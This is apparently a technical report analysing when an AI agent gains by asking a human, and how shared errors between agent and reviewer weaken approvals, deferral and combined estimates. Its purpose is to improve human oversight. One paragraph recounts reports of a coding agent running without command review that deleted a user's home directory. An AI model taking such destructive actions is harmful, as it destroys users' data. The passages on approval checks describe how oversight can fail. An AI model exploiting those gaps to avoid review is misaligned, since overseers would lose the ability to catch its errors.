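# How correlated errors between an AI agent and a human change the value of asking

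## What an agent gains by asking, and what it means for errors to be correlated

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing code or booking a flight. An agent that is unsure what to do next can ask a person. How much the answer helps depends on how accurate the person is and on whether the person tends to be wrong about the same things as the agent. When both make the same mistake, asking takes up the person's time without correcting it.

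Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's file storage and finds a folder of old data tables. The team's inventory, which lists the programs that read each file, has no entry for the folder. The agent is fairly confident that nobody uses it, but deletion is permanent, so the agent asks a competent developer whether to go ahead. The developer checks the same inventory, finds no entry and says yes. But the inventory is eight months out of date, and a colleague has since written a billing program that reads those tables at the end of each quarter. The agent deletes files that are still in use, even though it asked first, because the developer relied on the same outdated inventory.

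Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most commonly, the model had full access to the machine, with no automatic review of its commands. It tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake. A developer would have had no particular reason to make the same mistake, so one who read the command before it ran would have had a fair chance of stopping it. In the outdated inventory example, by contrast, a reviewer who trusted the same document would have been unlikely to catch the error.

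### Three ways to use a person's answer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. They grade agents by the role left to the user. In this report, asking means that the agent pauses and requests an answer, a decision or an approval from a person, and two of their five roles, the consultant and the approver, come closest to this. For studying errors, however, it is more useful to ask what the agent does with the reply.

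The agent may simply replace its own answer with the person's, which is called handing over. It asks whether to delete the folder and does whatever the developer decides. Research on learning to defer studies when a model should do this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as passing the decision to a human without sharing any of its own information.

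With approval, by contrast, the person sees what the agent proposes and accepts or rejects it. Coding agents made this form familiar by showing the command they were about to run and waiting for permission, but it is no longer always the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now reviews the agent's actions for individual and team subscribers, and the agent returns to manual approval if the check blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

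Combining means that the system weighs the person's answer together with the agent's, so the person influences the decision but does not have the final say. For example, the agent might put the chance that the folder is unused at 90% and the developer might put it at 70%. A rule then merges the two figures and permits deletion only if the result is above a threshold.

Some of an agent's questions leave the person little room to be wrong. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions are about what the person wants, so the person is close to being the authority on them. Wang and colleagues assume in their model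 that a human's answers are correct, which is reasonable for such questions and lets them concentrate on timing and the limits of one person's attention. The assumption fails for questions of fact, such as whether a billing program reads a folder. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. A purchasing manager who tells an agent the longest delivery time the company accepts may be repeating an old figure, the same one the agent would have found in past orders.

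### The four outcomes

For a question with a right answer, the agent's own answer is right or wrong and so is the person's. That gives four outcomes.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | Both right: asking changes nothing | Only the human wrong: following the human introduces an error |
| **Agent wrong** | Only the agent wrong: following the human removes an error | Both wrong: asking does not produce the right answer |

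In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) base their measurements of human and AI judgement on these four outcomes. They call the share of cases where only the AI is wrong the "opportunity", and the share where only the human is wrong the "risk".

Both of those are shares of all cases. Two other rates describe the person separately from how often the agent errs. The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors on which the person is right, so it uses only the bottom row of the table. The false override rate is the share of the agent's correct answers on which the person is wrong, so it uses only the top row. If the agent is almost never wrong, the opportunity is small even when the person's catch rate is perfect.

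Error correlation is how much more often the agent and the human are wrong on the same case than chance would give. For right-or-wrong answers the usual measure is phi, which comes straight from the four counts:

phi = (both right × both wrong − only agent wrong × only human wrong) ÷ √(agent right × agent wrong × human right × human wrong)

Phi is 0 when the person is equally likely to err whether the agent is right or wrong, and 1 when the two make exactly the same errors. Shi and colleagues report a related measure, excess joint error, which is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected by chance given their error rates. Phi rescales this quantity so that it cannot exceed 1.

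Suppose an agent answers 100 questions like "may I delete this?" and gets 80 right. Two developers answer the same questions, and each also gets 80 right. The first relies on the same documents as the agent. The second uses other sources and errs no more often on the questions the agent got wrong than on the rest.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76 | 64 |
| Only the agent wrong | 4 | 16 |
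| Only the human wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 4 |
| **Catch rate** | 4 of 20, or 20% | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| **False override rate** | 4 of 80, or 5% | 16 of 80, or 20% |
| **Phi** | 0.75 | 0 |

The two developers are equally accurate, but the second catches four times as many of the agent's errors. Shi and colleagues make the general point that two equally accurate sources may have very little to offer each other if they fail on nearly the same items. But the second developer is also wrong on 16 questions that the agent had right, compared with 4 for the first, so handing over all 100 questions would give the agent 80 right answers with either developer. The second developer's independence helps only if the agent can accept the good corrections while rejecting at least some of the bad ones, which is why the form of asking matters.

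A high phi means asking is less useful when accuracy is held fixed, but it is much less informative when accuracy varies. Phi can reach 1 only when both parties are equally accurate. Imagine a third developer who gets just 10 of the 100 questions wrong, all of them among the agent's 20 errors. Phi is about 0.67, but the catch rate is 50% and the false override rate is zero, so this developer is a very good person to ask.

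Phi can be zero even when the agent and a developer often agree. On yes-or-no questions, the second developer gives the same answer as the agent 68 times out of 100, although their errors are independent, because both are usually right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe the same effect among jurors. One competent juror's "guilty" vote makes another's more likely because both respond to whether the defendant did it. So we can't infer much about shared errors from frequent agreement without knowing which answers were correct.

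Agents ask only about flagged cases, the ones where they are uncertain enough to stop. The four counts that matter are therefore the counts for those cases, which may differ considerably from the counts for the whole workload. Some questions are harder for almost everyone, so the cases an agent flags may also be the ones on which the developer is least reliable.

### When an answer is worth having

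In decision theory, the expected gain from asking is called the value of information. It is the result an agent can expect if it hears the answer before acting, minus the result it can expect if it acts now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for agents. The agent first finds the best action given its current beliefs. It then works out the best action for each reply it might receive and averages the results, weighted by how likely each reply is. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user of answering.

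Suppose, in the storage folder example, that deleting an unused folder is worth 1 unit, deleting one that a program still needs is worth −20, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The agent is 98% sure that the folder is unused, so deleting it at once is worth an average of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.58. If the agent could ask somebody who knew for certain, it would delete the folder only in the 98% of cases where that is safe, for an average of 0.98. The answer is therefore worth 0.40, and the agent should ask if the interruption does less than 0.40 units of harm. But if the agent asks the developer with the old inventory, who will say yes whether or not a program needs the folder, it will delete the folder just as it would have without asking, so the answer is worth nothing.

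The agent may not know this. If it assumes the developer is a well-informed outsider, it will calculate the value of asking as 0.40, ask, and end up more confident than it should be. An agent that misjudges how the other party's errors relate to its own will also misjudge how much it gains by asking.

The calculation rests on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces versions of it to L. J. Savage and to unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, doubt that the theorem always holds, and think the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On either view, a reply that could not have changed the action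 has no value for the decision.

Skyrms states that the proof assumes a decision-maker who is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly once the result is in and then choose the best act. An agent that obeys every reply doesn't meet that condition, and neither does one that treats each "yes" as fresh confirmation. An answer can lead such agents to a worse action, as when only the human is wrong and the agent defers. Asking is worthwhile when the changes for the better outweigh the changes for the worse, given how often each occurs and how much is at stake.

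### Two ways for errors to coincide

The developer with the old inventory did not need to see the agent's view to repeat its mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish opinions that causally affect each other from opinions that are merely correlated, and they illustrate mere correlation with the weather in a court case. If sunshine makes jurors see the good in a defendant, one juror's "innocent" makes another's more likely, even though the jurors have no influence on each other. A secret ballot does not remove this correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists such common causes, including shared evidence, such as witness reports, and shared concepts and methods. The inventory is shared evidence in this sense. Shared difficulty is also a common cause, since a folder with a misleading name can fool an agent and a developer who have never communicated.

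The other source of correlation is the exchange itself. Suppose that if the agent had asked an open question about the folder, the developer would have searched the code for programs that read it and found the billing program. Instead, the agent proposes deleting the folder and says that nothing uses it, and the developer glances at the proposal and approves. Seeing the proposal moved the developer's answer towards it. This effect is called anchoring, and experiments can measure its size. Asking for approval always carries this risk because it involves showing the person a proposal. Handing over the decision is safer, but the agent still has to describe the case, and a description that mentions only the inventory may steer the developer to the inventory.

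The two sources differ in how the person would have answered without seeing anything from the agent. If the person would still have been wrong, the errors have a common cause. If the person would have been right, the agent's proposal or its description of the case caused the error. Nobody observes both answers from the same person in the same state of mind, so the evidence has to come from many cases.

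We can measure how often people and AI systems are both wrong on the same case, without having seen each other's answers, by using cases that they answered separately and whose right answers have been established. The four counts and phi can be calculated directly from these data. Such data can't show what happens once people see a proposal. To measure that, we need to compare people who see the AI's answer with people who don't, on the same cases and with the AI's answers held fixed, ideally with random assignment. Shi and colleagues collected both unassisted and assisted judgements, but their records do not establish random assignment, so they treat the differences between the two conditions as observational.

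Everyday use of agents produces many approval logs, but these are harder to interpret. A developer may approve a bad proposal because they trust the same faulty document as the agent, because the proposal persuaded them, or because they clicked without reading it. The log looks the same in each case. Telling the cases apart requires asking the same question of people who have not seen the proposal.

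## Calculating the value of asking when answers are right or wrong

If we know how often the agent is wrong, how often the person is wrong, and phi, we can calculate exactly the catch rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that the person catches. We can then work out which of several people an agent should ask, and how unsure it should be before it asks any of them.

### The catch rate

Let eA be the agent's error rate and eH the person's. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share eA × eH of all cases. Rearranging the definition of phi gives the share for any degree of correlation:

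share both wrong = eA × eH + phi × √(eA × (1 − eA) × eH × (1 − eH))

The person misses one of the agent's errors when both are wrong. Dividing this share by eA therefore gives the fraction of the agent's errors that the person misses, and the catch rate is the rest:

catch rate = 1 − eH − phi × √(eH × (1 − eH) × (1 − eA) ÷ eA)

The first part, 1 − eH, is just the person's accuracy. The last term is the deduction for correlated errors. The same steps give the false override rate:

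false override rate = eH − phi × √(eH × (1 − eH) × eA ÷ (1 − eA))

A positive phi lowers both rates, because someone who tends to be wrong when the agent is wrong also tends to be right when the agent is right.

Suppose an agent is wrong on 5% of cases and could ask any of four developers.

| Developer | Accuracy | Phi | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 10% |
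| Correlated 90% | 90% | 0.3 | 51% | 7.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.3 | 66.5% | 3.5% |

The 70% developer catches more of the agent's errors than the 95% developer, despite making six times as many mistakes. Between the two 90% developers, a phi of 0.3 lowers the catch rate by 39 percentage points.

That is a large effect for a correlation that many people would call weak. In 1,000 cases, the agent gets 50 wrong and a developer who is right 90% of the time gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they share about 5. With a phi of 0.3, they share about 25. The effect comes from the 20 extra shared errors, which are only 2% of all cases but about 40% of the agent's errors.

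A given phi matters more when the agent's errors are rarer. The factor √((1 − eA) ÷ eA) is 1 when the agent is wrong half the time, 4.4 when it is wrong on 5% of cases and about 10 when it is wrong on 1%. At a 1% error rate, a person who is 90% accurate and has a phi of 0.3 catches fewer than one in 200 of the agent's errors. These figures aren't a forecast, because there is no reason to expect phi to stay the same as an agent improves. They do mean that a phi measured with a weak agent is a poor guide to how useful the same person would be to a strong one.

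### How large phi can be

Phi can reach 1 only for equally accurate parties because two parties can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate of them is wrong. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, set out this limit for any two events, and an appendix to *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a paper on investment, writes out the largest phi it allows. In the notation used here, that is:

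largest phi = (smaller error rate − eA × eH) ÷ √(eA × (1 − eA) × eH × (1 − eH))

For an agent with a 5% error rate, the largest possible phi is 1 with a 95% accurate person, 0.69 with a 90% accurate person and 0.35 with a 70% accurate person. At 0.69, the 90% accurate person is wrong whenever the agent is, so the catch rate is zero. But a 97.5% accurate person whose mistakes all fall among the agent's has a phi of 0.70 and still catches half of the agent's errors. We therefore need to know both error rates to judge how harmful a phi of about 0.7 is.

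Phi also has a lower limit. With the 5% agent and a 90% accurate person, it is about −0.08, reached when the two never err together. Negative correlation could therefore raise the catch rate here from 90% to at most 100%, while positive correlation could lower it to zero.

Pohle and colleagues argue that phi often understates how strongly two events depend on each other. They give the example of a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23. They prefer measures such as Cole's coefficient, which is 0.83 for the same data. For a positive association, Cole's coefficient divides the excess overlap by the largest excess that the two frequencies allow.

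When the person is wrong at least as often as the agent and the correlation is positive, the catch rate is the person's accuracy multiplied by one minus Cole's coefficient. The coefficient is 0.44 for the correlated 90% developer, so correlation removes 44% of the catches that an equally accurate independent developer would make.

### Four developers and 100 flagged cases

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will be wrong more often on the cases it asks about. Suppose it asks about 100 cases and is wrong on 40 of them. If a developer's chance of error depends only on whether the agent is right, the catch rates and false override rates above still apply. If the developer's answer is also final, asking removes (40 × catch rate) errors and adds (60 × false override rate) errors.

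| Developer | Agent errors removed | New errors added | Net errors saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 90% | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| Correlated 90% | 20.3 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| 70% | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| 95% | 26.6 | 2.1 | 24.5 |

The 70% developer is now the worst person to ask, because overturning 18 correct answers cancels most of the benefit of catching 28 errors.

Suppose that whenever the agent and the developer disagree, the system finds out which is right. The system then adds no new errors, and the savings are those in the first column of numbers (36, about 20, 28 and about 27). The 70% developer moves from last place to second, ahead of much more accurate colleagues.

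So independence can outweigh a large gap in accuracy, but only if the system resolves disagreements well. When the gap is small, as with the independent developer who is 90% accurate and the other who is 95% accurate, the independent one prevents more errors even if the developer's answer is final, because so many of the flagged cases are agent errors.

Suppose the system settles each disagreement correctly with the same probability, whichever party is right. The 70% developer becomes more useful than the correlated 90% developer once that probability exceeds about 63%, and more useful than the 95% developer once it exceeds about 92%.

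Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when two conditions hold. Decisions that side with the human against the AI must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that side with the AI against the human.

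They also examined seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first answers and the AI's in only three of the studies. In a study of knee scans, the radiologists and a simulated AI disagreed 507 times, and the final answer was right 248 times, or 49%. The radiologists usually kept their answer when they were right (202 of 223 cases) but seldom switched when the AI was right (46 of 284). In a study of colorectal lesions, one of the three where the final decisions were more accurate than both, the final answer was right in 69% of disagreements. Neither 49% nor 69% would be enough for the 70% developer to overtake the 95% one.

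The calculation for the four developers also assumes that, once we account for whether the agent was right, a developer is equally likely to err on flagged and unflagged cases. This may well be too generous. If the agent flags cases that are hard for everyone, the developer will do worse on them. If the independent 90% developer gets 25% of the flagged cases wrong, whether or not the agent was right, the net saving falls from 30 errors to 15. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. For example, if the agent and the developer share a faulty source that makes both of them confident, the agent won't flag the resulting errors, and the errors it does flag will be easier than average for the developer to catch.

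### When correlation makes no difference

Suppose the agent hands over every case. The change in accuracy is the share of cases where only the agent is wrong, minus the share where only the person is wrong:

(eA − share both wrong) − (eH − share both wrong) = eA − eH

The shared errors cancel, so correlation has no effect, as with the two 80% accurate developers who answered all 100 of the agent's questions.

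Over 1,000 cases, with an agent that is wrong in 5% of them, the independent 90% developer removes 45 errors and adds 95. The correlated 90% developer removes about 25 and adds about 75. Both increase the total by 50 errors. The 95% developer leaves the total unchanged, so they are the best of the four to hand every case to, even though they catch fewer errors than two of the others.

The same cancellation applies to a random sample. If the agent hands over one case in twenty at random, the expected change is one twentieth of the difference between the accuracies. An agent can also sample at random without intending to. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), six vision-language models diagnosed why a simulated robot had failed at a task, and their stated confidence had almost no relation to whether their diagnoses were correct. An agent that used such a score to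 choose its questions would in effect be asking about a random sample.

Correlation matters once the agent's doubt picks out its errors. On the 100 flagged cases above, the agent is right on 60. The correlated 90% developer is right on about 75.5% of them and the independent one on 90%, so the net savings are 15.5 and 30. If we already knew a developer's accuracy on the flagged cases, we wouldn't need phi to work out the effect of handing those cases over. Phi is useful when we know only the accuracy over the whole workload, because it lets us estimate how much lower it is on the cases the agent will ask about.

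Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, state this as a break-even condition. Handing over a fixed set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon, and it is right on 92.7% of test days. On the days it would refer to a reviewer, it is right 93.05% of the time, so a reviewer must be more accurate than that to help. In simulations, a 90% accurate reviewer lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and a 95% accurate reviewer raised it to 93.6%.

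The model was no worse on the days it referred for review because Yu and colleagues chose those days by how serious a mistake would be, as well as by how uncertain the model was. They weighted a missed warm day about 33 times as heavily as a false alarm, so even a small chance of a miss triggered a review. Their simulated reviewers were equally accurate on every day, so correlated errors could not appear in the results. They note that real reviewers may do worse on difficult cases.

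### How unsure an agent should be before it asks

To decide about a single case, let p be the probability that the agent's own answer is wrong. Let k be the cost of asking, L the loss from a wrong answer, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. If the agent acts alone, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks and adopts the person's answer, it pays k and still suffers the loss L in two situations:

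- both are wrong, which has probability p × (1 − c)
- only the person is wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × f

Asking is better when k + L × [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f] is less than p × L. Rearranging this gives the rule:

ask when p > (k/L + f) ÷ (c + f)

Suppose a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as an interruption, so k/L is 0.05. With the independent 90% developer, the agent should ask when it thinks its chance of being wrong is above 15%. With the correlated 90% developer, the threshold is 22%.

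| Developer | Threshold when k/L = 0.05 | Threshold when k/L = 0.01 | Threshold as L grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 90% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| Correlated 90% | 22% | 15% | 13.5% |
| 70% | 35% | 31% | 30% |
| 95% | 12% | 6.4% | 5% |

If an agent will adopt whatever answer it gets, some doubts are too slight to justify asking, however much is at stake. As the last column shows, the threshold falls only to f ÷ (c + f) as L grows.

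This is because L multiplies the harm from the person's mistakes as well as the agent's. Raising the stakes makes the interruption matter less by comparison, but it doesn't make the person more likely to be right. The correlated 90% developer's error rate is about 8% when the agent is certain to be right, and it rises by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in the agent's doubt. The two are equally likely to be wrong when the agent's doubt is 13.5%. Below that, the developer is more likely to be wrong than the agent, so handing over the decision increases the expected harm from mistakes, and the increase grows with the stakes.

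The central error in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) is "missed support", where an agent acts alone when support would have improved its output. An agent makes the opposite mistake when it hands over decisions below the floor. Safety rules that encourage asking will tend to reduce missed support but make this second mistake more common, so both are worth measuring.

### Unequal stakes

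The floor falls if the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. In the storage folder example, suppose the agent wants to delete the folder and will leave it alone if the developer objects. A correct objection prevents a loss of 20 units, while a mistaken one forgoes a gain of only 1. The general rule becomes:

ask when p > (k + f × loss from a mistaken objection) ÷ (c × loss from a wrong action + f × loss from a mistaken objection)

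If asking has no downside, it is worthwhile once the agent's doubt exceeds about 0.6% with the independent 90% developer, or 0.8% with the correlated one. Asking about an irreversible deletion therefore makes sense at a far lower level of doubt than asking which of two options is right when either mistake would be equally bad. Correlation still reduces what the answer is worth. If the agent is 98% sure the folder is unused, asking the independent 90% developer is worth 0.26 units and asking the correlated one is worth 0.13. Asking somebody who knew for certain would be worth 0.40.

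Unequal stakes also let the agent take the safer action without asking. Once its doubt exceeds about 5%, leaving the folder alone is better than deleting it. In their river study, Yu and colleagues assigned a loss of 1 to a review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. An automatic rule that raised the alarm whenever that had the lower expected loss averaged a loss of 0.596 per day. Their main referral method did only slightly better with a perfect reviewer, at 0.567, and much worse with a 70% accurate one, at 1.563, even after they adjusted it for the reviewer's errors.

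### What it takes to resolve a disagreement

One might hope to avoid the floor by having the agent weigh the person's answer instead of adopting it. With a bare yes or no and equal stakes, this doesn't help. After a disagreement, the probability that the agent is the one in the wrong is

p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

This is more than one half exactly when p is above f ÷ (c + f), which is the same floor. If p is below the floor, a well-calibrated agent would keep its own answer even after the person disagreed, so the reply would be worth nothing. If p is above the floor, the agent should always side with the person, which in effect lets the person decide.

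To do better, the agent needs more than the bare answer. If a developer says "no, the billing program reads that folder," the agent can open the program and check. If the developer says "no, but I'm guessing," the agent has a reason to give the objection less weight. Either reply helps the agent separate the 70% developer's 28 good corrections from the 18 bad ones. The value of independence therefore depends partly on whether people give reasons and whether the agent can verify them.

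The gain can be greater still if the person passes on evidence. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with four possible labels, each fixed by a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. The machine sees only one fact and the expert sees only the other, so each can narrow the label down to two and is right half the time. Any rule that chooses in advance whose answer to use is therefore right at most half the time. If the four combinations are equally common and each party guesses the fact it can't see, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, which is the most that choosing between their answers could achieve, even with perfect judgment. But a system that receives both facts is always right. This is a reason for an agent to ask what the person knows about a folder before asking for permission to delete it.

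### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer derives the asking rule differently. In earlier work on rejection learning, a model could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, so it declined the cases it was least confident about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that somebody then has to decide those cases and may be bad at them. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is unreliable on tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, it may be better for the model to answer anyway. They proposed training the model to improve the accuracy of the whole system, including the person who decides the cases it declines. They also proved that their method reduces to rejection learning when the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case.

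A person with the same chance of error on every case has a phi of 0. A fixed penalty for declining is therefore appropriate when errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a fixed penalty leads the model to hand the person too many of the cases they are more likely to get wrong.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the best possible rule is to defer on a case with features x when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right, given x. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies a closely related problem, in which a model can call on another that uses more compute. Its rule includes a penalty for deferring, so the system defers only when doing so raises the probability of being right by more than the penalty.

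The threshold derived above is the deferral rule with the person's error probability written out as p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f. The deferral rule is more general because it allows the person's reliability to vary in any way from case to case, while the threshold treats c and f as fixed. This lets an agent apply the threshold with only those two numbers and an estimate of its own doubt.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on doubt works as well as the best rule if ranking cases by the first model's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second. This condition holds when c and f are fixed, but it can fail when the second party is a specialist. Suppose an agent has 30% doubt about each of two folders, one belonging to a program the developer wrote and the other to a system nobody on the team remembers. The developer is likely to know about the first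 and to be guessing about the second. An agent with a single threshold will ask about both folders or neither, so it will either ask a useless question or miss a useful one.

Some current rules for when to ask leave out the dependence between the agent's errors and the person's. Pathak and Krishna calculate when a robot should ask a person why it has failed. In their model, the person names the correct cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time, whether or not the robot's own diagnosis was right. A correct repair carries a loss of 1 unit, a wrong one 10 units more, and a question 3 units. The robot should then ask when its own diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. This threshold rises to 82% if the loss from a question is 1 unit, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

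If the person instead names the correct cause in only half of the failures the robot misdiagnoses, and everything else stays the same, the robot should ask only when its diagnosis has less than about a 36% chance of being right. A robot that kept the 59% threshold would ask many questions that weren't worth asking.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) estimate the dependence directly in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. They choose one expert as a reference and learn how often each alternative is wrong when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If the agent is the reference and the person is the alternative, those two rates are f and 1 − c. In their worked example, the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and the alternative is wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The alternative's overall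 error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. This calculation doesn't require the errors to be independent, and in this example they are correlated, with a phi of 0.5. The alternative is as accurate overall as the reference but catches only 40% of the reference's errors.

### Accuracy given what the agent already knows

Mozannar and Sontag's rule uses the expert's accuracy conditional on x, which is all the information the system has about the case before it asks. This accuracy matters when an agent hands over a decision, and it may be very different from the person's overall accuracy.

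Suppose a developer is right about 90% of all folders, but only about 60% of old folders that are missing from the inventory. The agent already knows that the folder in question is old and missing from the inventory, so it should expect the developer to have a 60% chance of being right. If the agent is 70% sure of its own answer, handing over the decision makes an error more likely, even though the developer is right 90% of the time overall.

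Once the agent has the right conditional accuracy, any remaining correlation doesn't affect the value of handing over. Suppose 100 folders look identical to the agent, and it would get 70 right while another developer would get 80 right. Handing them all over gains 10 correct answers, however many errors the agent and developer share, because the agent can't choose among the folders. If the agent can combine its answers with the developer's, the overlap matters again because it determines how often they disagree and how many errors can be corrected.

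A person's knowledge can also be worth more than their accuracy suggests. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of one party's information as the improvement it makes possible beyond what the other party already knows. They prove that this marginal value can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of what the information is worth by itself. In their example, doctors treat a rare disease only when the diagnosis is sufficiently certain. A physician's bedside observations and an AI's analysis of past records may each be too weak to justify treatment alone but strong enough together.

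## Limits on what a second, correlated estimate can add

Many questions an agent might ask have numerical answers, such as what something will cost or how likely it is to fail. Estimates are almost never exactly right, so we learn little by sorting them into right and wrong. We need to know how large the agent's and the human's errors are and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose an agent drafting a budget needs to estimate the average cost of moving one of a company's databases to a new provider. The costs of individual moves have a standard deviation of $5,000. The agent averages the bills for 25 past moves, which gives its estimate a typical error (standard deviation) of $1,000. A developer averages the 16 moves they remember, for a typical error of $1,250. Neither estimate is biased toward being too high or too low. The value of asking the developer depends on how many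 of the 16 moves are already among the agent's 25.

### The best weighted average

Let sA be the standard deviation of the agent's errors and sH that of the human's. Rho is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It does the same job as phi, but it takes account of the size and direction of each error. If the agent puts a weight w on the human's estimate and 1 − w on its own, the best weight is:

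w = (sA² − rho × sA × sH) ÷ (sA² + sH² − 2 × rho × sA × sH)

The combined estimate then has this error variance, which is its average squared error:

error variance = sA² × sH² × (1 − rho²) ÷ (sA² + sH² − 2 × rho × sA × sH)

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit both results to a 1969 paper on forecasting by Bates and Granger.

In the budget example, rho is the number of shared moves divided by 20, which is the square root of 25 × 16.

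| Moves the agent already has, out of the developer's 16 | Rho | Weight on the developer | Typical error after combining | Cut in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.39 | $781 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.29 | $945 | 11% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0 | $1,000 | 0% |

With 10 shared moves, the developer still knows of six moves that the agent has never seen, yet the answer reduces the typical error by only $55. This is partly because the agent receives a single figure, and whatever weight it gives that figure, the 10 shared moves count for more than the others. If the developer lists the moves instead, the agent can average all 31 and cut the variance by 19%. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied this kind of dependence between experts' opinions, which comes from shared information.

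### Where the value reaches zero

Asking reduces the error variance by

sA² × (sA − rho × sH)² ÷ (sA² + sH² − 2 × rho × sA × sH)

This is zero exactly when rho = sA/sH, which here is 1,000 ÷ 1,250, or 0.8.

When the agent's estimate is $1,000 too high, the developer's will on average be too high by $1,000 × rho × sH/sA. This is $0 if rho is 0 and $625 if rho is 0.5, so moving some way towards the developer's estimate tends to reduce the agent's error. If rho is 0.8, it is $1,000. The developer's estimate is then as likely to be above the agent's as below it, whichever way the agent is wrong, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't show how to correct the agent's.

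An answer can reach this point without being a copy. In the last row of the table, the developer did a separate calculation and probably got a different figure, but used only methods the agent already had. Radchenko and colleagues give the example of a forecast that equals another forecast plus unrelated noise. A developer who had seen the agent's figure and half remembered it would produce such an estimate.

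The zero point depends on how accurate the person is. The next table shows how much the error variance falls for four developers, with the agent's typical error held at $1,000.

| Developer's typical error | Rho = 0 | Rho = 0.5 | Rho = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 61% | 43% | 36% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| $1,250 | 39% | 11% | 0% |
| $2,000 | 20% | 0% | 0%, or 20% with a negative weight |

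Independence can make up for a lot of inaccuracy. A developer whose errors are twice as large as the agent's but independent of them is worth twice as much as one who is as accurate as the agent but has a rho of 0.8. But a developer who is more accurate than the agent is worth asking at any correlation, because the agent could always adopt their figure. When the developer's typical error is $800 and rho is 0.8, the agent can do no better than to adopt the developer's figure.

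### Beyond the zero point

If rho is higher than sA/sH, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative. Shared mistakes can raise rho above 0.8 in the budget example, though shared records can't. Both parties might rely on the same inflated quote, the developer more heavily. The developer's estimate then tends to be wrong in the same direction as the agent's, but by a larger amount.

Radchenko and colleagues explain why this is useful in principle. If the less accurate of two very similar forecasts is the higher one, both are probably too high, and the best estimate lies below them. At a rho of 0.95, the developer's weight is −1. If the agent estimates $20,000 and the developer estimates $21,000, the best estimate is $19,000. The error variance falls by 19%, which is more than the developer's estimate would reduce it at a rho of 0.5.

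To use a negative weight, the agent must know rho very accurately. Suppose it has compared 30 past pairs of estimates and measured a rho of 0.95. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.98. If the true value is 0.90, giving the human's estimate a weight of −1 makes the error variance 6% higher than if the agent had never asked. If it is 0.80, the variance is 56% higher.

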